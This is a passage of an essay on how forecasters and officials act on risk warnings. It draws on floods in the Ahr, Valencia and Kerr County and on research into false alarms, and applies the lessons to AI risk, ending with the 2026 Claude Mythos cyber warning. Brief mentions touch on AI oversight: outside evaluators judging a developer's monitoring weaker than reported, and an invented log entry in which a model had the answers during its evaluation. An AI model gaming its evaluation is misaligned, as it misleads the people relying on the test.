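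The chief prosecutor's office confirmed the decision in October 2025. Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz's *Ahrtal FAQ* explains that the office judged only whether anyone had committed a crime, not whether the response was good. The parents of a 22-year-old victim then asked a court to order charges. *StPO II* (Burhoff, 2026) reports that the court rejected their application in May 2026 because its 4,156 pages contained no complete account that the judges could follow without searching the files. In October the parents filed a complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court (Rhein-Zeitung, *Eltern von Ahrtal-Flutopfer legen Verfassungsbeschwerde ein*, 2026).

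The state government has also asked an administrative court to strip the former district head of his pension for breaches of duty during the flood. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht* (2026) reported on 3 December that the court had not set a hearing date. More than five years after the flood, no court has ruled on how well he did his job.

### Valencia, October 2024

On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. Spain's weather agency had issued a red warning, its highest level, at about 7:30 that morning. The University of Valencia had cancelled the day's classes the evening before. But early in the afternoon, the president of the regional government, Carlos Mazón, said he expected the storm to weaken by about six.

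Many of the victims lived near the Poyo, a ravine that is usually dry. Around noon the river basin authority reported a flow of 264 cubic metres per second there. By 16:15 it was reporting less than 30. In its next message about the ravine, at 18:43, it reported 1,686. The regional emergency committee had been meeting since 17:00, with the authority's president taking part by video. The two bodies still dispute whether the authority should have told the committee about the rise sooner or the committee should have watched the live readings.

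The regional government sent an alert to phones at 20:11, after streets in several towns had been under water for an hour or more. It advised people to avoid travelling in the province but did not tell them to go upstairs. Mazón reached the emergency centre at about 20:30.

Salomé Pradas, the regional interior minister, was in charge of the emergency. A week later she said on television that she had learned only that evening that the phone alert system existed, then corrected her statement. In October 2026 the investigating judge found clear signs that Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, who ran the regional emergency agency, could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that the judge faulted them for not knowing their own powers and for the wording of the alert. Barrionuevo's *La jueza de la DANA señala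 a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026) reports her finding that an alert telling people to go to upper floors could have saved lives. The investigation is still open, and no court has convicted either of them.

Who was responsible is still in dispute. In September the judge argued that Mazón's own defence incriminates Pradas, according to Diari La Veu del País Valencià's *La jutgessa sosté que la "tesi exculpatòria" de Mazón inculpa Pradas* (2026). Mazón has left the presidency but is still a member of the regional parliament, so only a higher court can investigate him. Marco (2026), in *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat*, describes him as a kind of "potential suspect" who has joined the proceedings. Mazón had said he did not know of any deaths until well into the early hours, but messages that the mayor of Valencia gave the judge contradict this, according to RTVE's *Mazón,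 a la alcaldesa de Valencia durante la dana* (2026). In one, he predicted dozens of deaths. The mayor testified that the two did not speak until 02:32, according to RTVE's *La alcaldesa de Valencia asegura ante la jueza* (2026).

### Kerr County, Texas, July 2025

The same pattern largely held in Kerr County, where flooding on the Guadalupe River killed more than 110 people early on 4 July 2025. The US National Weather Service had issued a flood watch the previous afternoon, although much more rain fell than it expected. It issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m. and a flash flood emergency, its most serious alert, at 4:03 a.m.

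At a legislative hearing in Kerrville later that month, the county's emergency coordinator testified that he had been ill and asleep. The sheriff had learned of the flooding only after 4 a.m., and the head of the county government was out of town. At 4:22 a firefighter asked for a phone alert to residents along the river, and the dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received the alert about an hour later and others much later.

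| Flood | Forecast | Communication | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahr | Extreme rain forecast for the region; river forecast unsteady and too low | No office combined emergency calls with reports from the valley | Evacuation advice came 65 minutes after the highest alarm |
| Valencia | Red warning early that morning | No message about the Poyo for two and a half hours while it rose | Phone alert came 88 minutes after the message giving 1,686, and did not tell people to go upstairs |
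| Kerr County | Flood watch the day before, with too little rain | Weather service warnings went out while key officials slept | A request for a phone alert had to wait for a supervisor |

In each flood, officials took about an hour or more to turn a clear sign of danger into an instruction to the public. A better forecast would have given everyone more time, but it would not have shortened that delay. The officials could have done much of the work beforehand by agreeing on who could send an alert and what it would tell people to do.

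### Forecasters beside the people who decide

The US National Weather Service tries to shorten the delay by having its forecasters work directly with emergency managers, an approach it calls impact-based decision support. Each of its 122 local forecast offices has a post for a warning coordination meteorologist, who spends much of the year getting to know local officials. During major storms and wildfires, the service also sends forecasters to emergency operations centres and fire camps. The practice is older in aviation, where forecasters have worked inside US air traffic control centres since 1978, the year after an airliner lost both engines in a thunderstorm and crashed.

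*Impact-Based Decision Support Services and the Socioeconomic Impacts of Winter Storms* (2020), by Jeffrey Lazo and colleagues, is the main attempt to measure the benefit. It compares two large snowstorms around New York, one in December 2010, before the practice was well established, and one in January 2016. Transport and power supplies generally had less disruption or recovered faster in the second. The comparison is encouraging, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the forecasters, because the storms differed and New York had changed how it prepared for snow after its failure in 2010.

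Adding forecasters does not by itself build a relationship with local officials. In Texas, the office responsible for Kerr County had five people on duty that night instead of the usual two, but its warning coordination meteorologist position had been vacant since April. Nobody has shown that filling it would have saved lives, but it is reasonable to think that someone who knew the county's officials well would have been more likely to call them at 1:14.

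A forecaster in the Ahr command room could have helped officials interpret the forecast for Altenahr when it fell by a metre at about half past six. They needed somebody to tell them whether the danger had eased or the model was performing poorly. Officials often read a lower number as good news, and a phone call from the forecaster would have been enough to prevent that.

No country can afford a forecaster in every town hall, so most officials will always work from a written product.

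### Ten officials and a national warning

*Warning cultures in practice* (Da Costa, Cloke and colleagues, 2026) shows what officials do with such a product when nobody is there to explain it. In Luxembourg the national weather and flood services send the same warnings to everyone, and each municipality decides how to respond. The law requires municipalities to protect their territory from floods but does not specify how. In March 2025 the researchers spent about four and a half hours with ten officials, including the mayor, from a town that flooded in July 2021. The officials worked through warnings for a flood that developed over three simulated days and explained at each stage what they would do.

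The officials paid little attention to the official warnings. Several found them too frequent and too general, and one had deleted the national alert app in annoyance. Instead, they compared foreign weather services, water-level apps and what they could see from the window. One complained, "We have to calculate the weather ourselves."

Much of the trouble was that the bulletins gave rainfall in litres per square metre, which the officials understood but could not convert into a river level. The mayor knew from experience that 15 to 20 litres could raise the river by about a metre within a day, and he thought the colour of the official warning did not fit that amount. He also knew that high water takes about seven hours to arrive from one town upstream and two more from another, information that he told the researchers "you will not find in any app".

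The session also revealed by chance that the officials did not know the flood service had replaced its terms "vigilance, pre-alert, alert" with colours about ten weeks earlier. They learned of the change when the researchers showed them the new bulletins. Without the session, a real flood in January would have been the first time they saw the colours.

The study covered one town, and the officials spoke in front of their mayor, although the researchers alternated written answers with discussion to limit the mayor's influence. The lead researcher also ran the session, translated it and coded it alone. The study is better evidence of how warnings can fail than of how often they fail.

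The researchers conclude that national services should design warnings for individual municipalities together with the officials who will use them, and that the warnings should have clear triggers. One official said people want to know when to put sandbags in front of their garages. A useful bulletin for this town might therefore state that the river will probably rise by about a metre by six in the evening, and that sandbags need to be in place by four. The forecasters would supply the rain forecast and its probability, while the officials would supply the expected rise in the river, the travel times and the sandbag instructions, because the national service doesn't know these.

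For an AI warning, the hospital network would have to supply details about its own operations. A security agency can estimate the chance of an attack, but only the hospital knows that its payroll and patient records share one login, or that it takes eleven days to order new servers.

### Exercises and decision games

The Luxembourg session was a research project, but it also served as an exercise and revealed the vocabulary problem in an afternoon. A rehearsal would also have exposed the missing rota and the poor phone reception in the Ahr district. The federal civil protection academy is in the district's main town, but the former district head never sent his staff there for training, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Ansturm der Kommunen auf Katastrophenschutzkurse* (2026). Other towns and districts have filled the academy's courses since the flood.

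Games can teach people how to use a probability. *Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast* (2016), also led by Louise Arnal, describes a game that forecasters and academics played at workshops in 2015. Players decided whether to protect a town from flooding and how much they would pay for a forecast. Their offers depended partly on how good they thought their earlier forecasts had been, and they tended to link forecast quality to their own performance. An official who loses money in a game and blames the forecast can then have a useful conversation about it without any real losses. The players already worked with forecasts, though, so officials may behave differently.

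An exercise does little good unless someone fixes the problems it reveals. In July 2004, US officials rehearsed their response to a fictional Hurricane Pam that flooded New Orleans and stranded many residents. They had not finished the follow-up work, partly for lack of money, when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later.

### When the forecaster sells the model

Flood forecasters earn the same whether the town floods or not. With AI, officials often depend on information from a company that makes money from the model being assessed. The company may understate a danger to avoid delaying a release, or overstate it to impress investors with the model's capabilities or to encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Because the bias can go either way, an official can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a few points. Given the experiment by Thaler and colleagues,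 a vague statement from a developer also deserves a follow-up question.

In late 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| Developer | Evaluators | Access | Control over what they publish |
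|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six staff of METR | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | Its other outside evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
| OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Within a scope agreed with each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

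METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public version would have been more reassured than the reviewers were.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish. Even with that power behind them, examiners can become too close to the people they watch. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

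Redactions and delays matter more for warnings than for ordinary research. A narrow redaction may do no harm to a report on last summer's models, but in a warning it could remove the one detail a hospital needs to protect itself. A month's delay may use up the whole lead time. An official who intends to rely on an embedded evaluator should therefore ask in advance whether the evaluator can call a government about an urgent danger before the company has checked the text, and whether published reports will show where the company removed something and who paid for the work. If the evaluator must wait for the company's check, the official still depends on the company for urgent warnings, however good the published reports are.

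### Forecasts that nobody asked for

People who have tried to bring forecasting into government often complain that forecasters answer precise questions that no official has asked. Forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question about AI capabilities while the official is still trying to work out which risks to watch. A minister may never see the result, because their private office can send back a submission as too technical if it contains a bare percentage.

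The same practitioners tend to think the number is most useful for starting an argument. If two advisers discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, the disagreement is worth an hour of the official's time. Commercial forecasters report that their better clients ignore the headline figure and ask what would happen if one of the assumptions changed. Some of these people make their living from training or advising clients, so they have a reason to prefer conversation to published forecasts, but their account fits the record of the US intelligence agencies' prediction market.

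Forecasters sometimes have to raise questions themselves, because an official is unlikely to ask about an ability that a model gained last week. They can bring the official five or six possible questions, without probabilities, and ask which answers would change a decision this year. They can also add one that the official did not choose and explain why it belongs on the list. If a forecast then surprises the official, they will at least know why the question was asked.

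### Before the first urgent call

The forecaster should have four things in place before ringing anybody in an emergency.

1. Named contacts. Each side needs a first contact and a deputy, with numbers that work at four in the morning. In Kerr County the three officials who mattered most were asleep, ill or away. Somebody should ring the numbers every few months to check them, and the person who answers should be able to act without finding a supervisor.

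2. A shared vocabulary, on one page. It should define the event, the period, and any colour or level that the forecaster uses. If either side changes a term, it should ring the other, because the Luxembourg flood service changed its terms and the officials did not notice.

3. One rehearsal. Two hours with an old or invented forecast is enough for a start. The forecast should fall before it rises, as it did at Altenahr, and one key person should be absent. The participants should write the actual message to staff or the public, since the wording of Valencia's alert is now part of a criminal investigation. They should also put a name and a date next to everything that went wrong.

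4. A written division between who forecasts and who decides. The forecaster gives the probability, what has changed since the last one and the latest time for acting. The official chooses the action and answers for it. The forecaster may still say what they would do if the official asks, as long as both of them know that it is advice.

For the security agency and the hospital network, the last of these could be as short as this:

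"The agency estimates the chance of an attack that would take patient records offline for more than a day, and rings the head of IT if that chance doubles within a week. The head of IT decides whether to disconnect the backups and needs nobody's approval. If the head of IT does not answer within 15 minutes, the agency rings the deputy, who has the same authority. The agency tells the network what to do only if asked, and the network passes on the agency's figure unchanged. Both sides record the time of each call, the figure given and the decision."

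## Plan for false alarms and missed events

Sooner or later the security agency will warn the hospital network of an attack, the head of IT will disconnect the backups, and no attack will come. The agency then has to worry that the hospital will ignore its next warning. Many forecasters believe that people stop responding to warnings after several false alarms, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. Most tests of this effect concern tornado warnings in the United States, about three in four of which are false alarms. The results conflict, partly because some researchers counted deaths, some asked people what they had done, and others ran experiments.

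### Casualties in places with many false alarms

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared more than 20,000 US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for each tornado's strength, how often tornadoes struck the area and how much warning people had. When the area's false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average), expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher.

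This is the most worrying result in the field, because warnings exist to prevent deaths, and death counts don't depend on what survivors remember. But the records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that nobody measured. For instance, their storms may be harder for residents to see as well as harder to forecast.

*Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) looked for the same effect in the summer 2018 floods in western Japan. Across 127 municipalities, a higher false alarm ratio was associated with more deaths, more injuries and larger property losses. Missed events had no clear effect. The evidence is weaker than the number of municipalities suggests, because the researchers gave every municipality the ratio for its prefecture, and there were only four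 prefectures. They did this because Japan publishes few records of how its flood warnings turned out. They also had to take the ratios from the 2018 floods and assume that earlier warnings had performed the same way. The link could simply mean that the flooding in some prefectures was both worse and harder to forecast.

### What people remember and what they do

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, each within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning in the person's county. The interviews covered 17 events between 2008 and 2010. Most of the counties had official false alarm ratios above 50%, but 65% of people answered 1 or 2 when asked how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10.

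Forecasters calculate the official false alarm ratio by counting a county's warnings over several years. Residents base their perceived ratio on the sirens they heard and the weather they saw, and nobody tells them afterwards that a warning was a false alarm. They also disagree about what "false alarm" means. About 41% of the interviewees described a reasonable warning that did not come true. For 35%, it was a warning given without good reason, and a few of them thought that forecasters had lied. For 7%, it was a siren test or a fault.

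A county's official false alarm ratio did not predict how often residents thought false alarms happened, but it did predict how they responded. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio, the odds that somebody took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter instead of doing nothing were about 39% lower. Residents' own ratings of false alarm frequency made no difference. It is odd that a ratio people don't notice should change their behaviour, and the researchers urge caution about this result. Only 11% of the households they tried took part, and 31% of the interviewees were over 65, compared with about 13% of the counties' residents.

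A larger survey, *Cry Wolf Effect?* by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, did not find the effect. In the summer of 2016, about 4,160 adults in twelve south-eastern states answered online questionnaires. On average, they rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the official false alarm ratio in their counties averaged 87%. For about 30% of them, every tornado warning in their county over the previous five years had been a false alarm. The official ratio did not predict how frequent people thought false alarms were or whether they had acted on a warning. Those who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously also notice more false alarms.

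This survey could easily have missed a real effect. The official ratio was high almost everywhere, so few places had a low ratio for comparison. An average county had about 13 warnings in five years, so a single extra tornado would have moved its ratio by eight points. The survey's scale also ran from "never" to "certainly" instead of measuring a share of warnings, so some of the gap between 39 and 87 comes from how the question was asked.

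Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed a tornado-prone region and reached the opposite conclusion. People in places with more warning errors perceived more errors, those who perceived more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less willing to take shelter. The cry wolf theory predicts all of this, but the last finding concerns a hypothetical warning, and people are poor judges of how they would react to a siren. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, 58% expected to listen more carefully after a false alarm and 44% expected to be more critical, so at least some people expected both.

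The same respondents mostly associated false alarms with relief and gratitude, and they felt no angrier afterward than during the warning. This makes sense for a tornado, since a family that shelters in the bathroom for half an hour loses little and is glad to find the house standing. Hospital staff who cancel a day's operations over a false alarm may be less grateful because the disruption is greater.

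### Experiments on false alarms

Unlike a survey, LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game controlled how many false alarms people saw. Each night, 354 psychology students could pay $1,000 to treat the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), one group received advice with the economically sensible number of false alarms, 29 out of 45 recommendations to salt (64%). Another group received 38 false alarms out of 56 recommendations (68%). The second group trusted the warnings less, followed the advice less often and earned less money.

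The effect was moderate, and slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance or decisions. A very low rate made decisions worse. Telling people the chance of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms did. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* similarly describes an experiment in which flat recommendations to act persuaded fewer people than probabilities did. The recommendations implied false certainty, which made them easier to discredit. A message with both a probability and a recommendation had most of the benefits of each, but explaining how the forecasters had turned the risk into a recommendation was not a substitute for giving the probability.

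The students lost only play money and a chance at a prize, but the experiment is still the best evidence that false alarms themselves reduce compliance, because the researchers varied the false alarms and kept the rest of the game the same. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to give the probability along with the recommendation. The agency should tell the head of IT "8%, and we recommend disconnecting the backups", not just "disconnect the backups".

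### When trust runs down

A small loss of trust after each false alarm could add up over many years. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated 1,000 years of floods and warnings to see what this would do. In their model, trust (T) runs from 0 to 1 and changes after each year:

- T rises by 0.1 after a correct warning.
- T falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood.
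- T stays the same after a quiet year with no warning.

Memory of past floods (E) also runs from 0 to 1. It jumps after a damaging flood and halves every 25 years. The town's preparedness is 0.5E + 0.5T, and higher preparedness reduces the damage when a warning is correct. In one run, several false alarms within about ten years reduced trust so much that a severe flood twelve years later did more damage than it would have in a model without trust, even though the forecasters had warned of it.

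When the model left out trust and assumed that precautions cost nothing, the best policy was to warn at almost any probability. Including trust raised the best warning threshold, because each false alarm made the next flood more harmful. In the hypothetical record of 380 flood forecasts, warning at 20% cost the least money and produced 26 correct warnings, 74 false alarms and 14 missed floods. In this model, trust would take 26 steps up and 88 steps down under that policy, so it would spend most of its time near zero.

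An agency shouldn't raise its threshold on that basis alone. The researchers chose the step sizes rather than estimating them from data. The model assumes that false alarms reduce trust, so it can't be evidence that they do. It also treats a forecaster who said "the river will flood" the same as one who said "20%", although the salting game suggests that the second forecaster would lose less trust.

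The model is more useful for showing when trust matters most. Floods are rare behind high levees, so people seldom see a warning come true, and the choice of warning threshold matters more than in a town that floods often. Warnings about AI catastrophes are an extreme case, since people may never see one come true. In the model, better forecasts also make it more important to adjust the threshold to how strongly false alarms and missed events each affect trust.

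### What a missed event does to trust

The best warning threshold in the model also depends on which error reduces trust more. Forecasters did better by warning less often when a false alarm reduced trust eight times as much as a missed flood, and by warning more often when the ratio was reversed. It is hard to say which assumption is more realistic, because there are far fewer studies of missed events than of false alarms.

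The clearest evidence comes from an online experiment with members of the UK public, reported in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024). In each of ten rounds, participants saw the forecast chance of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and said how much of their 500 points they would pay for protection. For the first nine rounds, one group got accurate forecasts. A second group got forecasts that often exaggerated the risk, so it could expect a false alarm in 47% of seasons, compared with 14% for the first group. A third group got forecasts that often understated the risk, so it could expect an extreme season without a warning as often as the second group could expect a false alarm.

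People who had experienced many false alarms paid less than others for protection when they received a warning, and about the same when they did not. People who had experienced many missed events paid more with or without a warning. They also gave less weight to the percentage, which made them likely to overspend on low-probability warnings. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the percentage itself. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use probabilities, but also uncomfortable, because people in two of the groups kept using percentages that were often badly wrong.

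Ripberger and colleagues found that perceived misses reduced trust in the weather service, which in turn made people less willing to respond to warnings. But a missed event may also teach some people that the danger is real, so they buy sandbags, even as others conclude that forecasters may not see it coming and stop listening to them. Kotani and colleagues describe a survey after the 1999 landslides in Hiroshima that also suggests missed events can teach people the danger is real. Residents took an evacuation notice as a stronger sign of danger after a missed event and as a weaker one after a false alarm.

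A missed event may harm institutions more than households' behaviour suggests. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière with the failure to warn people at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand. No major eruption followed the evacuation, yet later reviewers judged it justified, while officials in the other three cases drew lasting criticism. These are a few famous cases, and people naturally remember deadly eruptions better than inconvenient evacuations.

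### How forecasters overcorrect

Forecasters also react to their own errors. Tornadoes killed more than 500 people in the United States in 2011, and forecasters tried hard to reduce false alarms afterward. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they were using "a higher threshold for warning", and their skill had not changed. By 2015 the false alarm ratio had fallen from 73% to 70%, and the share of tornadoes with a warning had fallen from 75% to 58%.

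The ratio hides how much changed. If each correct warning covers one tornado, the figures work out like this:

| For every 100 tornadoes | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning | 75 | 58 |
| Missed tornadoes | 25 | 42 |
| False alarms | about 203 | about 135 |

Forecasters avoided about 68 false alarms but missed 17 more tornadoes, one for every four false alarms avoided. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, and if his results show cause and effect, some people did respond better. But a three-point fall in the false alarm ratio is a very small improvement for a public that could not tell 87% from 39%. It seems too small to justify leaving people in 17 more places without a tornado warning.

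Forecasters can also overcorrect by warning so often that people treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. In 2014 the Japanese government advised local authorities to issue evacuation notices early without worrying about false alarms. Kotani and colleagues describe an experiment that compared this policy with one of issuing few notices. Frequent notices made people more likely to evacuate at first, but the effect faded, and people who had become used to frequent notices took the absence of one as a reason to stay.

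Better forecasts can reduce both false alarms and missed events. Japan's flood warnings were once right 17% of the time and caught 80% of floods. In 2017, after the weather agency had adopted better measures of how rain reaches rivers, they were right 41% of the time and caught 95% of floods. AI forecasters mostly can't make such improvements yet, so they can only choose which error to make more often.

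### How much of this applies to officials

Nearly all of the evidence concerns households, students and paid volunteers. None of these researchers followed officials through a series of warnings to see whether the false ones made them slower to act. The closest case is the Luxembourg town whose officials paid little attention to national warnings, but it involves only ten people, and their main complaint was that the warnings did not fit the town.

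The effect may be weaker among officials, because they can call the forecaster, ask why nothing happened and look up how earlier warnings turned out. But a false alarm has worse consequences for them than for a family, because they have to justify the spending to a council or a board. Their loss of trust in the forecasts also does more damage, since a head of IT who ignores a warning puts every patient in the network at risk, not just one household. A forecaster should therefore assume that false alarms matter to officials at least as much as to the public, and spend more effort explaining each one.

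### When a successful precaution looks like a false alarm

It is often hard to tell whether a warning about AI risk was a false alarm. Suppose the bank from the earlier example patches its payment software early and no attack comes that month. If the chance of an attack without the patch was 10%, and patching stops 60% of attacks, the chance of a quiet month was 96%. If the warning was exaggerated and the chance without the patch was only 1%, the chance of a quiet month was 99.6%. These figures are so close that a quiet month is almost no evidence of whether the warning was accurate, but the board will probably remember that it spent £350,000 and nothing happened.

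Evidence about the true risk has to come from banks that did not patch. Among fifty similar unpatched banks, the chance that none suffered an attack is about 0.5% if each bank's true risk was 10%, and about 60% if it was 1%. Attackers often hit several banks at once, so the fifty cases are not fully independent, but even a rough count is far more informative than the bank's own month without an attack. The agency that issued the warning is the right body to collect this evidence.

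Such comparisons can still be disputed. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong when the date changed. Critics called the warnings a false alarm and noted that countries that spent far less also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries relied on software that others had already repaired.

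AI developers can count the dangerous requests their classifiers block, but they can't always tell which blocks were false alarms, because a curious student and a would-be poisoner may type the same question. A developer can honestly report only how many serious attempts it saw, how many got through, and what it could not see.

### Warnings without a date

Many AI warnings also give no date by which they can be judged wrong. A statement that AI "could soon" allow criminals to shut down a power grid can never formally count as a false alarm, because "soon" sets no deadline. But after a few years without such an attack, the audience decides that the warning was wrong anyway.

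A forecaster who gives a date also needs to revise the figure as time passes. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of some catastrophe within ten years, with the risk spread evenly. After four quiet years, the chance for the remaining six should be about 6%. A forecaster who still gives 10% for those six years has raised the yearly risk by about two thirds. There may be good reasons for that, such as much more capable models, but the forecaster should give them. Otherwise people will notice only that the danger always seems equally far away.

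### Warnings from different sources

Tornado warnings come from one national service, which can be judged on its own record. Warnings about AI come from developers, former employees, campaigners, government institutes and a United Nations panel, and cover risks from fraud to extinction. A minister who hears them all will find it hard to track each source's record separately. If newspapers report that AI could kill everybody by the end of the decade and no catastrophe happens, the security agency's careful 8% forecast for hospitals may lose credibility too. Similarly, in simulations of flood warnings, false alarms in one region reduce preparedness in neighbouring regions.

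Forecasters can't stop people from pooling warnings, but they can make it harder. The security agency should name itself in every warning, refer to its own record and say plainly what the warning does not cover: "This forecast is about attacks on hospital records, not AI in general." Familiarity may also help. In telephone interviews by Trainor and colleagues, people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer than others did. But they may have trusted the providers because they noticed few false alarms, so this doesn't show that a forecaster who earns trust gets more patience.

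### The charge that the AI industry cries wolf

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. It released the model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited the episode ever since to argue that the industry keeps announcing dangers that do not arrive, and that companies benefit from the announcements because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. In 2026 they repeated both complaints in response to Anthropic's warning about its model Claude Mythos and to AI researchers' extinction forecasts.

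Most low-probability warnings should not come true. If a forecaster issues 20 independent warnings and each has a 5% chance of coming true, there is a 36% chance that none of them does. But such a run is still some evidence that the forecaster overstates the risk. If the real chance each time was only 0.5%, there was a 90% chance that none would come true, which makes this outcome about 2.5 times as likely as it would be at 5%. That is a reason for officials to be somewhat more sceptical of the next warning, but not to ignore it.

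After a false alarm, forecasters can credibly say the chance was always small only if they stated a low probability at the time. OpenAI gave no probability in 2019, and neither did the researcher who wrote in 2026 that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Readers reasonably took such statements as predictions, and a forecaster who explains only afterwards that the chance was small sounds evasive. Without a recorded probability, the same defense can also excuse any number of bad warnings.

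GPT-2 is a poor example for either side. OpenAI presented the delay as a precaution and did not say how much misuse would count as harm, or by when. Whether it was a false alarm therefore depends on the definition, as it did for the people who answered the tornado survey. Someone who means "a reasonable warning that did not come true" and someone who means "a warning without good reason" could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether GPT-2 was a false alarm.

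The complaint about motives is more serious, because stating a probability does not address it. Companies gain attention from frightening announcements, but the warnings can still be true. An official can set the motive aside by asking for evidence that someone outside the company has checked, and by looking at what the company did. For example, a company that delays a profitable release has given up revenue to act on its warning.

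### Four steps before and after a warning

A forecaster can prepare for most of these problems. None of the researchers above tested the whole procedure, but each step is based on their findings.

1. State the expected number of false alarms. This belongs in the first agreement with the official, before any warning. The agency might write: "We will ring you when the chance of an attack in the next month reaches 10%. If our figures are right, about nine calls in ten will come to nothing." For 20 such calls, two attacks are the most likely result, but anything from none to four would be unremarkable. It also helps to describe a warning as a period of raised risk, as fire services do with their danger ratings. Few people call a day of high fire danger a false alarm because no fire started.

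2. Set an expiry date. On that date the agency withdraws the warning, renews it with a fresh probability or replaces it, and it contacts everybody who received it. Tornado warnings simply lapse, which leaves residents to work out for themselves what happened. An expiry date also tells the head of IT when to reconnect the backups.

3. Keep a public log. The agency enters each warning on the day it issues it, with the event, the probability and the expiry date, so that nobody can adjust the forecast later. If a warning is too sensitive to publish, the agency can give a sealed copy to an auditor and publish it when the danger has passed. The log must include events that came without a warning. An agency that records only its false alarms will be tempted to raise its threshold, as US tornado forecasters did. An outside body should compare the probabilities with the outcomes once there are enough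 of them.

4. Explain afterwards what was and was not wrong. The agency should do this within a week or so of the expiry date, while the official still remembers the decision. The explanation should cover three things that people tend to run together: whether the danger was real, whether the probability was reasonable given what the agency knew, and whether the precaution made a difference. More than a third of the tornado interviewees thought of a false alarm as a warning without good reason. An agency that stays silent leaves them free to assume that.

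A log of four entries might look like this. The cases are invented.

| Warning | Expiry | What happened | What was and was not wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March: 10% chance of an attack on any bank that uses a named payment program | 3 April | No attack on the banks that patched. Attackers broke into two that had not | The danger was real and patching probably helped. The agency expected the attacks two weeks later than they came |
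| 12 May: 8% chance that an attack takes a hospital network's records offline | 12 June | No attack, and no attempts on similar hospitals | This fits an 8% forecast but would also fit a lower one. Nothing shows that the precaution was needed |
| None | – | 20 July: an attack closes a pension provider for four days | A missed event. The agency had a report of the method from abroad and did not pass it on |
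| 2 September: 30% chance that criminals use a new AI model to attack water companies | 2 December, withdrawn 20 September | A tester found that the model had been given the answers during its evaluation | The warning was unjustified, because the agency had not checked the test. It now asks for a second test before it warns |

The agency will be most reluctant to publish the last two entries, but they add the most to its credibility. A log without mistakes looks like advertising. An official who has read about the faulty test has some reason to believe the agency when it calls the May warning reasonable.

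## A warning about one AI model: Claude Mythos in 2026

The best-known AI warning of 2026 would be hard to record in a log like the security agency's, because nobody publicly gave it a probability or defined the event. In March, Anthropic was telling US officials that its new model, Claude Mythos, was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Nine days after the briefings became public, the heads of several of the largest US banks met at the Treasury to discuss the model. Security specialists still disagree about whether the warning justified such a fast response.

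### Private briefings and a public headline

On 29 March, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that its then-unreleased model Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". The phrase is Axios's summary, so the officials may have heard a more careful warning. One person briefed on the coming models thought a large attack could hit that year. Fortune had obtained an unpublished blog post in which Anthropic called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

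The phrase includes a year, which many AI warnings omit. But nobody explained how big a "large-scale" attack had to be, or how likely one had been before. A rise in probability from 0.1% to 1% makes an attack much more likely, and so does a rise from 20% to 60%, but a bank should spend very different amounts in the two cases.

Axios's practical advice to companies was about staff who connect AI agents to work systems without supervision, a related but separate danger. A chief executive could act on that advice the same day, but the warning about Mythos came with no comparable instruction.

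### The restricted release and the Treasury meeting

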